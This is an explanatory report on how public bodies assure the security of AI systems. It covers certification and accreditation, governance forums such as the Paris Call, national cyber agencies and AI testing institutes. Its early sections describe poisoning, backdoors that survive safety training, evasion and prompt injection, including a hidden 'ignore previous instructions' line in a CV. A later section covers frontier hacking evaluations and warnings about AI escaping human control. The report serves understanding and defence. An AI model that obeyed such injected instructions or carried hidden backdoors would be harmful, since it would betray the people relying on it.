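# Cybersecurity assurance of AI systems by public bodies

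## What it means to assure the security of an AI system

Cybersecurity assurance of an AI system means showing with evidence that the system can withstand attack well enough for its intended use. An AI system here is an AI model together with the software, data, prompts, tools and interfaces through which people use it. The model is a mathematical function, often with billions of parameters, which a developer trains by fitting the parameters to examples. Some models classify or predict, such as by labelling an email as spam or a shape in a camera image as a pedestrian. Others, including the large language models behind chatbots, generate text, images or code.

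Public bodies have several roles in assurance. They buy AI systems, write or adopt security requirements, and supervise the firms that test and certify systems. Some also test systems themselves. A body with one of these powers may not have the others.

### Three questions about AI and security

People who ask whether an AI system is secure may mean one of three things. They may want to know whether outsiders can attack it, for example by stealing the data behind it or making it give an answer its owner never intended. They may want to know whether someone could use it to attack others, for example by finding exploitable flaws in another company's software. Or they may want to know whether it behaves safely in general, even without an attacker, which includes mistakes such as a medical chatbot getting a dose wrong. A product can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. A coding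 model with excellent defences may still write malware for any customer who asks, and a very accurate summariser may follow a command hidden in the document it summarises.

Cybersecurity assurance deals with attacks on an AI system. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard from two European standards organisations, defines cybersecurity for AI as the activities that keep a system resilient when malicious third parties exploit its vulnerabilities to alter its use, behaviour or performance, or to compromise its security properties. The wording comes from the EU's AI Act.

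American documents make similar distinctions. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats securing AI systems, defending against AI-enabled attacks and using AI for defence as three separate areas. NIST now lists the draft under *Cyber SI Profile*, because a September 2026 executive order told US agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "AI", as *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, excludes inaccuracy and similar flaws that arise without an attacker.

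Jailbreaks fall only partly within security assurance. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past the restrictions its owner has placed on it. Vassilev and colleagues list "misuse" as a separate attacker's goal, alongside disrupting a system, corrupting its output and extracting its secrets. If a supplier claims that the restrictions hold, whether a jailbreak defeats them is a question about the system's security. How much harm the released answer could do to other people is a separate question that takes different expertise to judge.

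### How attackers exploit a learned model

In data poisoning, an attacker manipulates the data a model learns from. Developers of large models gather text and images from across the web, and some public datasets are just lists of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can buy one of the listed domains and replace its pages, so that everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards trains on the attacker's material. The aim may be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger word. For CEN and CENELEC, data poisoning also includes tampering with the documents that a finished system looks up to answer a question.

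Model poisoning is an attack on the model itself. For example, a publisher might build a backdoor into a pre-trained model and put it on the internet, where a firm downloads it to save the cost of training its own. The firm cannot rely on further training to remove the backdoor, because researchers have found backdoors that persist after users train the model for their own purposes and after additional safety training.

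An evasion attack changes a model's input without changing the model. Small alterations to the image of a stop sign have led vision models to classify it as a speed limit sign. The alterations can be too slight for a person to notice.

Language models introduced prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in the model's input to change its behaviour. In the direct form, the user types the instructions, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to disregard its instructions and offer everything at a tenth of the price. For the indirect form, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One applicant, who has no access to the recruiter's system, hides a line of text in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve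 the candidate for interview.

The article's title refers to an older attack in which someone types commands in SQL, the database's language, into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers learned to prevent this with parameterised queries, which make the database treat whatever is typed into the form as data. A language model does not separate instructions from data in this way. It receives the recruiter's instruction and the applicant's CV as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Developers can label the CV as data, train the model to prioritise the recruiter's instruction, or try to detect suspicious input. David C accepts that such measures can lower the risk but doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully fixed, and is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword a command in endless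 ways.

Confidentiality attacks use a system's outputs to infer information that should stay secret. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a particular disease. An outsider who sends the model well-chosen queries may be able to infer from its answers that a certain person's record was in the training data, and so learn that the person has the disease. Other confidentiality attacks recover passages of the training data, the model's parameters or its operator's hidden instructions. Machine-learning researchers usually call all of these "privacy" attacks, which can make their papers hard to match with security standards.

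AI systems still need ordinary software security. Someone who steals an administrator's password can copy the model, read users' conversations and rewrite the operator's instructions without knowing any machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues point out that AI is software and has the weaknesses of software, including its dependence on components that other people wrote. They advise defenders to consider data, models, software, networks and storage together. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) treats AI security as a subset of cyber security and supplements a more general code for software. CEN and CENELEC leave conventional cybersecurity out of their draft on the understanding that it still applies, so a product could meet every AI-specific requirement while running on an unpatched server.

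The two sorts of weakness also combine. If a language model can send email or run commands, a successful prompt injection may let the attacker use those tools. The damage then depends on what the surrounding software allows, which an assessor who looks only at the model will miss.

### From a claim to a decision

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true. Nobody can collect evidence that a system is "secure" without knowing against whom and in what respect, so the claim must include both. A written requirement then turns the claim into something an assessor can check. Tests, documents and inspections supply the evidence, and the assessor judges whether it meets the requirement. Finally, a person with the authority to decide chooses whether to use the system.

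Suppose a city government wants to buy the recruiter's tool. The supplier might like to claim that hidden text in a CV cannot influence the tool at all, but if David C is right about language models, no evidence could support that. The supplier could more safely claim that hidden text cannot make the tool disclose another applicant's file. To support this claim, it could use ordinary program code to open one file at a time and block every other route to the rest. An assessor can check that restriction by reading the code. The claim that hidden text seldom changes a score is weaker, and only repeated testing can support it.

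The supplier in this example is the company that develops the tool and sells it under its own name. EU law calls such a company a provider and calls the city, which uses the tool under its own authority, a deployer. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, uses the terms developer and system operator for roughly the same parties. ETSI notes that an operator who changes a system can become a provider under the AI Act, so a city that retrained the tool on its own past appointments might take on legal duties it had assumed were the supplier's.

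A standards body writes the requirements, though they may start elsewhere. The UK government published its code in January 2025 as a voluntary document, intending it to become the basis of an ETSI standard, which ETSI issued that December. Writing requirements is separate from checking products against them. ETSI expressly states that it does not recommend any product or vendor, and a supplier who advertises a tool as "built to the ETSI standard" is giving its own opinion unless someone else has checked the tool.

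That someone may be a laboratory, which carries out the evaluation by examining and testing the system against written requirements. For the recruiting tool, its staff might plant hidden commands in sample CVs, try to extract other applicants' details and inspect the code that controls access to files. They record what they did and found in a report. A certification body then reviews the report and, if the results satisfy the requirements, issues a certificate. Certification is a third party's formal statement that a defined product, service or organisation meets stated requirements. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) reproduces the definition from the international vocabulary, "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons".

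Many suppliers can show a buyer a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for how an organisation manages the security of its information. The certificate is useful, but a company can hold one and still sell an AI tool that an attacker can manipulate by hiding a sentence in the text it processes.

Conformity assessment is a wider term that covers any procedure for showing whether stated requirements are met. It includes testing, inspection and certification, and a first, second or third party can do the work, according to *BS EN ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity assessment*, a page on the vocabulary from BSI, the UK standards body. Here the supplier is the first party, the city is the second party as the customer, and a third party is independent of both. A claim that the tool has undergone conformity assessment can therefore mean that the supplier checked its own work. ETSI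 recommends independent security testers but does not require them.

The city also needs some reason to trust the laboratory. An accreditation body provides it, through accreditation: formal recognition that a laboratory or certification body is competent and impartial. The accreditation body examines the assessors' methods, staff and independence, and does not examine the recruiting tool. (IAF, the International Accreditation Forum, which linked such bodies across borders, ceased operations on 1 January 2026; its website now refers readers to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.)

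Depending on the law, a public authority may make security requirements compulsory, choose which assessors can carry out compulsory checks, or order a supplier to correct a product. Governments also compare experiences in governance forums, which do not decide on individual systems.

The last step is authorisation, in which an official of the buying organisation decides whether to accept the remaining risk and let the system operate there. The responsible official at the city reads the certificate and the report, considers what the tool will have access to and what would follow if an applicant manipulated it, and then approves the tool, rejects it, or approves it with conditions. Test results cannot settle this decision. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend an acceptable level of risk because it depends so heavily on the application. A charity that sorts offers of help from volunteers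 and a police force that recruits officers could read the same report and reasonably reach opposite decisions. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong technology where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### Why a learned model is harder to assure than a written program

A payroll program has a specification that sets out the tax due on each salary, so a tester who finds a different figure has found a fault. Nobody can write a comparable specification for "score this CV for suitability"; if they could, they would have little need to train a model. Requirements for learned models therefore tend to be partial lists of things that must not happen, and even these can be hard to apply. When an oddly worded CV receives a high score, the tester may not be able to tell whether the applicant manipulated the model or deserved the score. Ordinary programs seldom have complete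 specifications either, but programmers have at least written down, in code, what the program should do in each case.

Testers also cannot try every possible input to a model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 to the power of 100, or about 10 to the power of 470, possible inputs of only 100 tokens, which is less than a page. A laboratory that tried a million of them every second for a year would get through about 3 × 10 to the power of 13. Testers of ordinary software cannot try everything either, but they can read the code, see, for example, that it treats all salaries within a tax band alike, and check a few from each band. Inputs to a learned model cannot be grouped this reliably. Evasion attacks succeed because two inputs that look the same to a person can produce different outputs.

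A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, however many there are. Cryptographers and makers of aircraft software use such proofs. In March 2025, however, Vassilev and colleagues found no comparable security proofs for the widely used machine-learning algorithms. They judged that formal verification, which checks a system by mathematical proof, still needed research before it could handle large models at an acceptable cost. One theoretical result they cite implies that if a model has any probability of an undesired behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. Inspection does not solve the problem, because auditors may be unable to find a flaw in a model's parameters, whereas they can often find one in published source code.

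Testing is still worthwhile because, as Vassilev and colleagues argue, it can close off many routes of attack and make a successful attack take more effort than most attackers will spend. Designers can also make some of the system's security independent of the model. For example, a few lines of ordinary code restrict the recruiting tool to opening one file at a time. That code can be checked by ordinary methods, and the restriction holds whatever the model does. David C recommends such safeguards over trying to block every malicious sentence. However, they don't protect the score itself, because the model has to produce it.

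Test results can also become out of date when the system changes. When programmers repair an ordinary program, they change particular lines, and testers can concentrate on what those lines affect. Retraining can adjust parameters throughout a model, so an update that improves the scoring of engineers' CVs may alter how the tool responds to hidden text in a nurse's. Behaviour can change even without retraining. Developers often quantise a model, storing its parameters with fewer digits of precision, so that it can run on cheaper hardware. Researchers have shown that widely used quantisation methods can turn a model that appears harmless at full precision into a harmful one. A laboratory that tested only the full-precision version would have had no reason to fail it. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat security testing.

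## Why a governance forum cannot approve a system's security

Suppose the brochure for the recruiting tool says the tool runs on a model "committed to international standards of AI security". The city's buyer asks what this means. The supplier replies that the model's developer, another company, signed a declaration on AI in Paris alongside several heads of government. The buyer now has to work out whether anyone has approved the tool.

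### Six questions about any approval

The buyer can put the same six questions to any body that is supposed to have approved a system:

- Does it have legal power to decide?
- Did it examine an identified version of the system?
- Against which written requirements?
- With what access to evidence?
- Were the assessors competent and independent?
- Can it follow up, and withdraw the approval if necessary?

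Anyone may publish an opinion of a product, but approving it requires legal power, which may come from a statute, a treaty, a contract or the rules of a certification scheme. A supplier may put the product on sale because of an approval, or an agency may connect the product to its files. One version of a model may resist attacks that another does not, so an approval of "the company's AI" does not identify a version that an agency could install. Without written requirements, nobody can tell which attacks the assessors considered.

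Assessors' access limits what they can find. If they can only type into a public chat window, they cannot read the code that stops the tool from opening another applicant's file. Their competence and independence affect how far the city should trust their findings, especially if the supplier pays them. Researchers keep finding new attacks, so someone must be able to reopen an approval and tell customers if it no longer stands.

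If a body has no power to decide, or never examined a specific version of the system, it has not approved the system. If the testers had poor access or a financial interest in the result, the body has still approved the system, but the city should trust that approval less.

### What the forums may do

The Internet Governance Forum, the oldest of the forums that now discuss AI, grew out of an argument about who should run the internet. The World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference that finished in Tunis in 2005, asked the UN Secretary-General to convene the Forum so that governments, companies, engineers and campaigners could discuss public policy. The summit's closing document, the Tunis Agenda, gives the Forum twelve tasks. Most consist of discussing, advising and exchanging information, and the Forum may make recommendations "where appropriate". Internet security is one of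 its subjects, but paragraph 77 gives the Forum "no oversight function", makes its process non-binding and keeps it out of the internet's technical operations.

Governments made the Forum permanent twenty years later. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*, from December 2025, gives the Forum a continuing secretariat and asks the Secretary-General for a plan to fund it. It also calls the Forum a platform for discussion and reaffirms what governments agreed in Tunis, so the Forum gained no authority over products.

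The UN created a similar meeting for AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), it is a "platform to discuss international cooperation" and to share lessons, including on developing secure systems. It meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, and its two co-chairs write a summary. The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting will also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. The mandate does not allow the meeting to evaluate products, and two days would hardly be long enough to evaluate one.

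The same resolution established a 40-member scientific panel, which looks more like a team of assessors. Candidates must disclose their financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, the Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint the members, from more than 2,600 candidates, for terms that run until February 2029.

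Some of these people are probably better qualified than the staff of many testing laboratories, but their job is to synthesise existing research in an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The resolution gives them no right to see a supplier's code. If they wrote about prompt injection, they would discuss language models in general, and the city would learn nothing about the version it was buying.

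In October 2023 the G7 governments agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, under the Hiroshima process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies that take part fill in a questionnaire about how they identify risks, protect their models and deal with incidents, among other things, and the OECD publishes the answers. Readers can compare companies and notice which ones give vague replies. But each company describes its own practices, chooses which evidence to mention, and answers for the whole organisation rather than for one version of a product.

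The Forum for Cooperation on AI is less official. Two think tanks, the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels, started it in 2020. They bring together outside experts and officials from several governments, including those of the United States, Japan and the UK, and publish reports with recommendations. Some of the officials may have considerable authority at home, but they do not transfer any of it to the think tanks by taking part.

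The declaration in the supplier's brochure is the Paris Call, which governments and AI companies signed on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

Of these texts, the Paris Call comes closest to describing an approval. Its signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" and to independent third-party evaluation, but "competent national authorities" establish or recognise those standards and are to oversee compliance. Developers make a weaker commitment to support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text does not specify who judges what is appropriate. The signatories also intend to establish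 a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, but no product can have met it because it has not yet been written.

The Paris Call also mostly addresses questions other than the city's. Its signatories want the framework to concentrate on dangerous misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and on models that escape human control. Whether a job applicant can manipulate a recruiting tool with a line of hidden text is instead a question about attacks on an AI system. The closest the Paris Call comes to this is a passage on people who remove a model's safeguards, for instance by "abliteration", which means altering an open model so that it stops refusing requests.

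*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it has no means of enforcement. For a buyer, the missing limits matter more than the missing penalties, because no model can fail without an agreed limit, so the buyer learns little from the fact that a model has not failed.

| Forum | Legal power to decide | Identified version | Written requirements | Access to evidence | Assessors | Follow-up and withdrawal |
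|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Governance Forum | None | No | None for products | None | None | Nothing to withdraw |
| UN Global Dialogue | None | No | None for products | None | None | Nothing to withdraw |
| UN scientific panel | None | No | None for products | Existing research | Independent experts, who assess research | Annual report on AI in general |
| OECD reporting framework | None | No, it covers a company's practices | The G7 code, in general terms | Whatever the company discloses | The company reports on itself | The company can update its report |
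| Forum for Cooperation on AI | None | No | None for products | None | None | Nothing to withdraw |
| Paris Call | None of its own; it relies on national authorities | No | A common framework, still to come | Developers' support "where appropriate" | Independent evaluators, whom it does not appoint | Plans to share incident reports; no approval to withdraw |

### How taking part comes to look like approval

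Attendance is the weakest thing that suppliers present as approval, though it can sound impressive. A company that has spoken at the Internet Governance Forum can truthfully write "presented at the United Nations" in its brochure. The General Assembly counted more than 170 national, regional and youth versions of the Forum in 2025, so companies have many other places to speak. The organisers of these events choose speakers for what they can say about policy, and have no reason to inspect anyone's software.

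A pledge is worth more, because the company has made a public promise that critics can hold it to. But a company's pledge does not show that the product the city buys is secure. The link is weaker still for the recruiting tool, because the signatory developed the model and the supplier built the tool. The signatory could keep every promise it made in Paris while the supplier connects the model to the city's files with careless code. A missing signature does not show that a product is weak, either. Stanciuc noted that Google and Meta had not signed, but that is not evidence of how well their models resist prompt injection.

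Pledges also describe future work, but readers can easily mistake them for reports of work already done. After the meeting, Macron announced that everyone had made commitments on three priorities, including better independent and public evaluation of the risks of the most advanced models. A hurried reader may think that independent evaluators have already examined the signatories' models.

The list of signatories needs a date because it differs between official pages published a day apart. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, and notes that the declaration is still open to new endorsements. The Dutch page of the following day lists nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The French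 and Dutch pages also include "verification" among the matters that need urgent results, while the Canadian page does not. This difference may matter little to diplomats, but a similar discrepancy over what assessors had checked would be a serious fault in a security certificate.

A self-report is probably the easiest to mistake for an approval, because its headings, technical detail and publication by an international organisation make it look like evidence. Suppose a developer writes that it tests all its models against prompt injection before release. Even if this is true, the city would still not know which attacks the developer tried, how many succeeded, or whether it released the model anyway. Publication on the OECD's website does not show that anyone at the OECD tested the model against attacks.

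The quickest way to check a claim of approval is to ask for the approval document. It should name the product and version, the requirements, the assessor and the date, and normally states when the approval expires. The buyer should then look for it on the issuer's website or write to the issuer, because a supplier can copy a logo. The phrases "aligned with", "committed to" and "in support of" should prompt this request, because they describe a company's attitude, and a supplier with a certificate would normally name it. If the supplier sends only a photograph, a list of signatories or a questionnaire, the buyer should record that nobody has approved the tool.

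The city can still use what it has received. If a developer has promised to support independent evaluation, the city can ask it to let a laboratory test the system. The developer can hardly object, and the city would learn something from a refusal. The city can also copy a public promise into the contract, which makes the promise binding on the supplier and gives the city a remedy if the supplier breaks it.

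### From shared guidelines to a European standard

Governments meeting in a forum that cannot approve products can still agree on advice, and that advice sometimes becomes the requirements that assessors later use. In November 2023, for example, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. The guidelines cover the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems. They were not binding, and endorsing them did not commit an agency to checking any product. But they gave a developer with customers in Japan and Canada one set of advice that the authorities in both countries supported.

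The UK government built on the guidelines in its code of practice, which it released as a draft for comment in 2024 and published in final form in January 2025. The code turned much of the advice into provisions, using "shall" for what a developer must do to comply and "should" for what the government only recommends. An assessor can answer yes or no when checking a "shall" provision, but two assessors could easily disagree about whether a company had followed general advice. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and, after national standards bodies had voted, issued the European standard that December, about two years after the guidelines.

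It is unclear how much the 18 countries' support contributed, because the UK had led the work on the guidelines and might have written its code anyway. The support probably helped most at ETSI, where a proposal backed by only one government would have been less likely to succeed. Either way, the process produced written requirements but nothing else that an approval needs.

The Paris Call could lead to something similar. Its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to set up a public repository, which might hold test methods and results. If they do, laboratories in countries with little experience of testing AI could start from methods developed elsewhere. The General Assembly also wants the Global Dialogue to help countries with less capacity, and it encourages donors to pay for delegates from developing countries to attend.

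Forums can do this work partly because they have no power over products. A company will discuss its failures more openly with people who cannot take its product off the market. Governments that would not let a foreign official judge their suppliers are willing to exchange information with that official.

### When governments accept each other's certificates

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement seems to contradict this, since a group of governments appears to have agreed to make a security approval valid in dozens of countries. Its members accept certificates from one another's schemes for evaluating IT products against the Common Criteria, an international security standard. According to Common Criteria's description of the arrangement, its purpose is to let people buy or use a certified product "without the need for further evaluation". A ministry in Cyprus, for example, can rely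 on a firewall's Swedish certificate. A Management Committee of senior representatives from the member countries oversees the arrangement. Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025) put the membership at 36 in August 2025, when Cyprus joined.

A laboratory in Sweden evaluates a particular version of the firewall, and Sweden's national scheme issues the certificate. The Management Committee gives guidance to the national schemes but does not evaluate firewalls. Cyprus accepts the certificate because it agreed, when it joined the arrangement, to trust the schemes that the arrangement had admitted.

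Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement jointly examine each other's certification bodies. A country that wants its certificates recognised has to go through a "shadow certification". The arrangement's *Management Committee Operating Procedures* (2004) require every member of the visiting team to have worked as a certifier for at least two years and to know how their own country accredits laboratories. The team reads the applicant's policies and procedures, then visits the scheme for two weeks to assess it. Schemes already in the arrangement also undergo "voluntary periodic assessments".

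This resembles accreditation, with governments' own certifiers as the inspectors. Its obvious weakness is that the inspectors may go easy on a colleague because their own schemes will one day need a good report too. But their own ministries will run products that the foreign applicant certifies, so those ministries have good reason to want a strict inspection.

The members have also limited how far they trust each other's certificates. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, published by Germany's certificate issuer, the Federal Office for Information Security, explains that a laboratory may examine a product more thoroughly than the arrangement covers, but the other members then recognise the results only up to the arrangement's limit. For most new certificates, that limit is the second of seven levels of scrutiny, or whatever a jointly written set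 of requirements for that type of product specifies. A ministry in Cyprus that needed more assurance would have to read the German report and judge for itself.

Recognition also expires. Since June 2019 the arrangement has moved certificates to an archive list after five years. Archiving means only that a certificate is old, not that anyone has found a flaw, but it lets a buyer look up a product and see whether its certificate is current. None of the forums in the table offers such a check, because they have no certificates to list.

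A government can belong to the Common Criteria arrangement without having the power to certify products under it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre stopped issuing certificates in October 2019, after concluding that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to cybersecurity as a whole and that few British developers or customers wanted certification. The UK is still a member, recognises other countries' certificates and helps to write requirements. New Zealand gave up its issuing role in 2021 and left Australia to run the scheme they had shared. Both governments can still attend the arrangement's meetings. In March 2023, the date of the latest figure the arrangement has announced, 18 members had schemes that could issue certificates.

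### Could a forum be given these powers?

Governments could create an international body to approve AI systems, but they would have to agree on its legal powers, give its staff a right of access to suppliers' systems and pay for laboratories. A comparable body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, holds an annual conference of its member states and also sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. The inspectors can enter because governments have signed safeguards agreements that let them in, and the conference alone would not give them that right.

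If a forum is defined as a body that does not decide on individual systems, then it is true by definition that it cannot approve one, and the argument is circular. The distinction still matters to buyers, because one organisation can host a forum and also carry out inspections, as the nuclear agency does. If a supplier says that such an organisation "supports" its product, the buyer has to find out whether inspectors examined the product or the supplier only attended a conference.

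Hosting a governance forum also conflicts with approving systems' security. The Internet Governance Forum has to be open to everyone with an interest and publish its proceedings, whereas a laboratory has to keep secret a supplier's source code and any flaws the supplier has not yet repaired. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic joined the discussions in Paris, which makes sense if the aim is to obtain commitments from their companies, but would be a poor way to choose the people who decide whether those companies' models are secure. Governments would also become more guarded, because a remark about a technical weakness could lose one of their own companies its approval. To keep its approvals credible, an organisation with both roles would need separate staff for each, confidential files and a rule that kept suppliers out of the decisions, which would in effect make it a certification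 body that also held conferences.

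## What cybersecurity agencies and AI institutes may test and decide

Since no forum has approved the recruiting tool, the city might write to its national cybersecurity agency instead. Some of these agencies can fine an electricity company, while others mostly publish advice. It is hard to tell from an agency's name which kind it is, so the buyer has to look up its legal powers.

A public body may have one or more of five functions: advising organisations, writing requirements, testing products or networks, certifying them (or supervising the firms that do), and enforcing rules with orders and fines. Organisations are free to ignore the advice. The buyer also needs to know whom each power covers, because most enforcement powers apply to government departments or operators of essential services, and a company that makes AI tools is usually neither.

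### What six agencies can do

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It calls itself the national technical authority for cyber security, and its guidance states that it is not a regulator. It wrote the Cyber Assessment Framework, which the regulators of energy, water and other essential services use to assess the companies they oversee, but only those regulators can penalise a company that falls short. The centre still runs a few assurance schemes, although it no longer issues Common Criteria certificates. If the city asked it about the recruiting tool, it could expect good advice on prompt injection, but not a decision on whether the product is secure.

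Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, unrelated to the UK standards body with the same initials) has much wider powers. Under its governing law, it sets minimum standards for federal IT, issues certificates, and can give orders to companies that provide essential services. It may also examine IT products on the market on its own initiative, require information from the manufacturer and, after hearing the manufacturer's side, publish its findings. These products would seem to include chatbots sold in Germany.

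France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, works under the Prime Minister. It licenses laboratories, certifies products based on the laboratories' reports, and inspects operators that the state considers vital. Since 2023 it has also been able to order a software publisher to warn users about a serious flaw. In 2025 the French government grouped ANSSI with three other public bodies in an AI evaluation institute, INESIA, without making it a separate legal entity.

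Under the 2019 Cybersecurity Act, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, drafts certification schemes when the European Commission asks for them. The Commission adopts the schemes, certification bodies in the member states issue the certificates, and national authorities supervise those bodies. ENISA does not certify products itself, so a supplier's claim that it did is false.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises everyone but gives orders mainly to federal civilian agencies. Its directives can require them to fix a flaw or remove a product. Its parent department used this power in 2017, before CISA existed, to make agencies remove software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. The directives do not bind the armed forces, city governments or manufacturers, though a manufacturer can lose its federal customers because of them.

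Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has several roles. Its head can give directions to the owners of critical computer systems and order audits of those systems. The agency also licenses firms that sell penetration tests and certifies products under the Common Criteria. Its October 2024 guidelines on AI, however, are voluntary, so it can require a power company to accept an audit but can only recommend one to the maker of an AI recruiting tool.

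| Agency | Advises | Writes requirements | Tests | Certifies or supervises certifiers | Enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Yes | Guidance that regulators use | Through approved laboratories | A few schemes of its own | No |
| German Federal Office for Information Security | Yes | Minimum standards for federal IT | Products on the market, on its own initiative | Both | Against essential services |
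| ANSSI | Yes | Rules and reference documents for certified products | Inspects vital operators | Both | Against vital operators; can order warnings about software flaws |
| ENISA | Yes | Drafts certification schemes | No | Neither | No |
| CISA | Yes | Directives for federal civilian agencies | Networks, at the owner's request | Neither | Against federal civilian agencies |
| Singapore's Cyber Security Agency | Yes | Codes for critical systems | Through approved laboratories | Certifies products | Against owners of critical systems |

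Suppliers do not need approval from any of the six bodies before selling an AI system. A buyer can check a claim about any other agency by reading the law or decree that created it and looking for what the agency may do and to whom, since an agency that may advise operators has very different powers from one that may give orders to manufacturers.

### The institutes that test frontier models

Since 2023, several governments have also set up institutes to study frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. The UK created the first, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that it aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and that it is the world's largest government team doing such research. The institute is part of a government department and has no statute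 of its own.

The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. It too began as an AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Its tasks were to reach voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, and assess foreign models.

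Both institutes get most of their early access by agreement. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. Testers usually send prompts to a model that runs on the developer's computers. The developer may also provide a version without the usual safeguards, or explain how the safeguards work. Anyone can download a model with published parameters, so the US centre needed no agreement with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to evaluate its models in 2025.

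The institutes publish only part of what they learn. The UK institute has published a trends report combining results from two years of testing, along with some individual evaluations. But it also works with Britain's national security agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and detailed instructions for defeating a safeguard are unsuitable for publication. Developers receive findings privately so they can fix the problems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the UK institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released.

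Neither institute presents its tests as approval. When the UK government launched its institute, it said that evaluations would not designate any system as "safe", partly because the available techniques could not justify such a conclusion. In November 2024, the two institutes called their first joint findings, on a version of Anthropic's Claude, preliminary and noted that their time and resources had been limited. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises the UK institute's expertise and states that it "is not a regulator".

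A test by one of these institutes is still much better evidence than a signed declaration, because skilled people with no stake in the sale have examined the model. But the institutes have no written pass mark and no authority to act on the result, so a supplier can truthfully write "tested by the AI Security Institute" about a model that did badly.

### Hacking ability and resistance to attack

The phrase "cyber evaluation" can mean two opposite kinds of test. In a test of hacking ability, the model plays the attacker. Testers might set up a computer with a known weakness, hide a string of characters on it, and give the model the tools to break in. The model succeeds if it returns the string. In a test of resistance, people or programs attack the model, for example with jailbreaks or prompt injection. Only a test of resistance helps the city judge the recruiting tool.

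The UK institute's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 were mainly of the first kind. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the model improved when the testers gave it more computing resources. Its score therefore depended partly on their budget, and a richer attacker might get more out of the same model. But the institute stressed that it had worked under controlled conditions, told the model explicitly what to do and given it access to the target, which an attacker would first have to get.

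The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks on 29 November 2026, and the government published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) the next day at Burnham's request. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the letter's figures on hacking. The institute had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone, measured by how long they would take a human expert, was doubling every eight months. By February, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then were improving faster still. Doubling every eight months multiplies task length by about 2.8 in a year, and doubling every five months by more than five.

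These measurements come from test tasks, whereas real networks have defenders who notice intruders. But Woollacott also writes that the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That is consistent with the institute's trend, although better detection or greater willingness to report could explain some of the rise.

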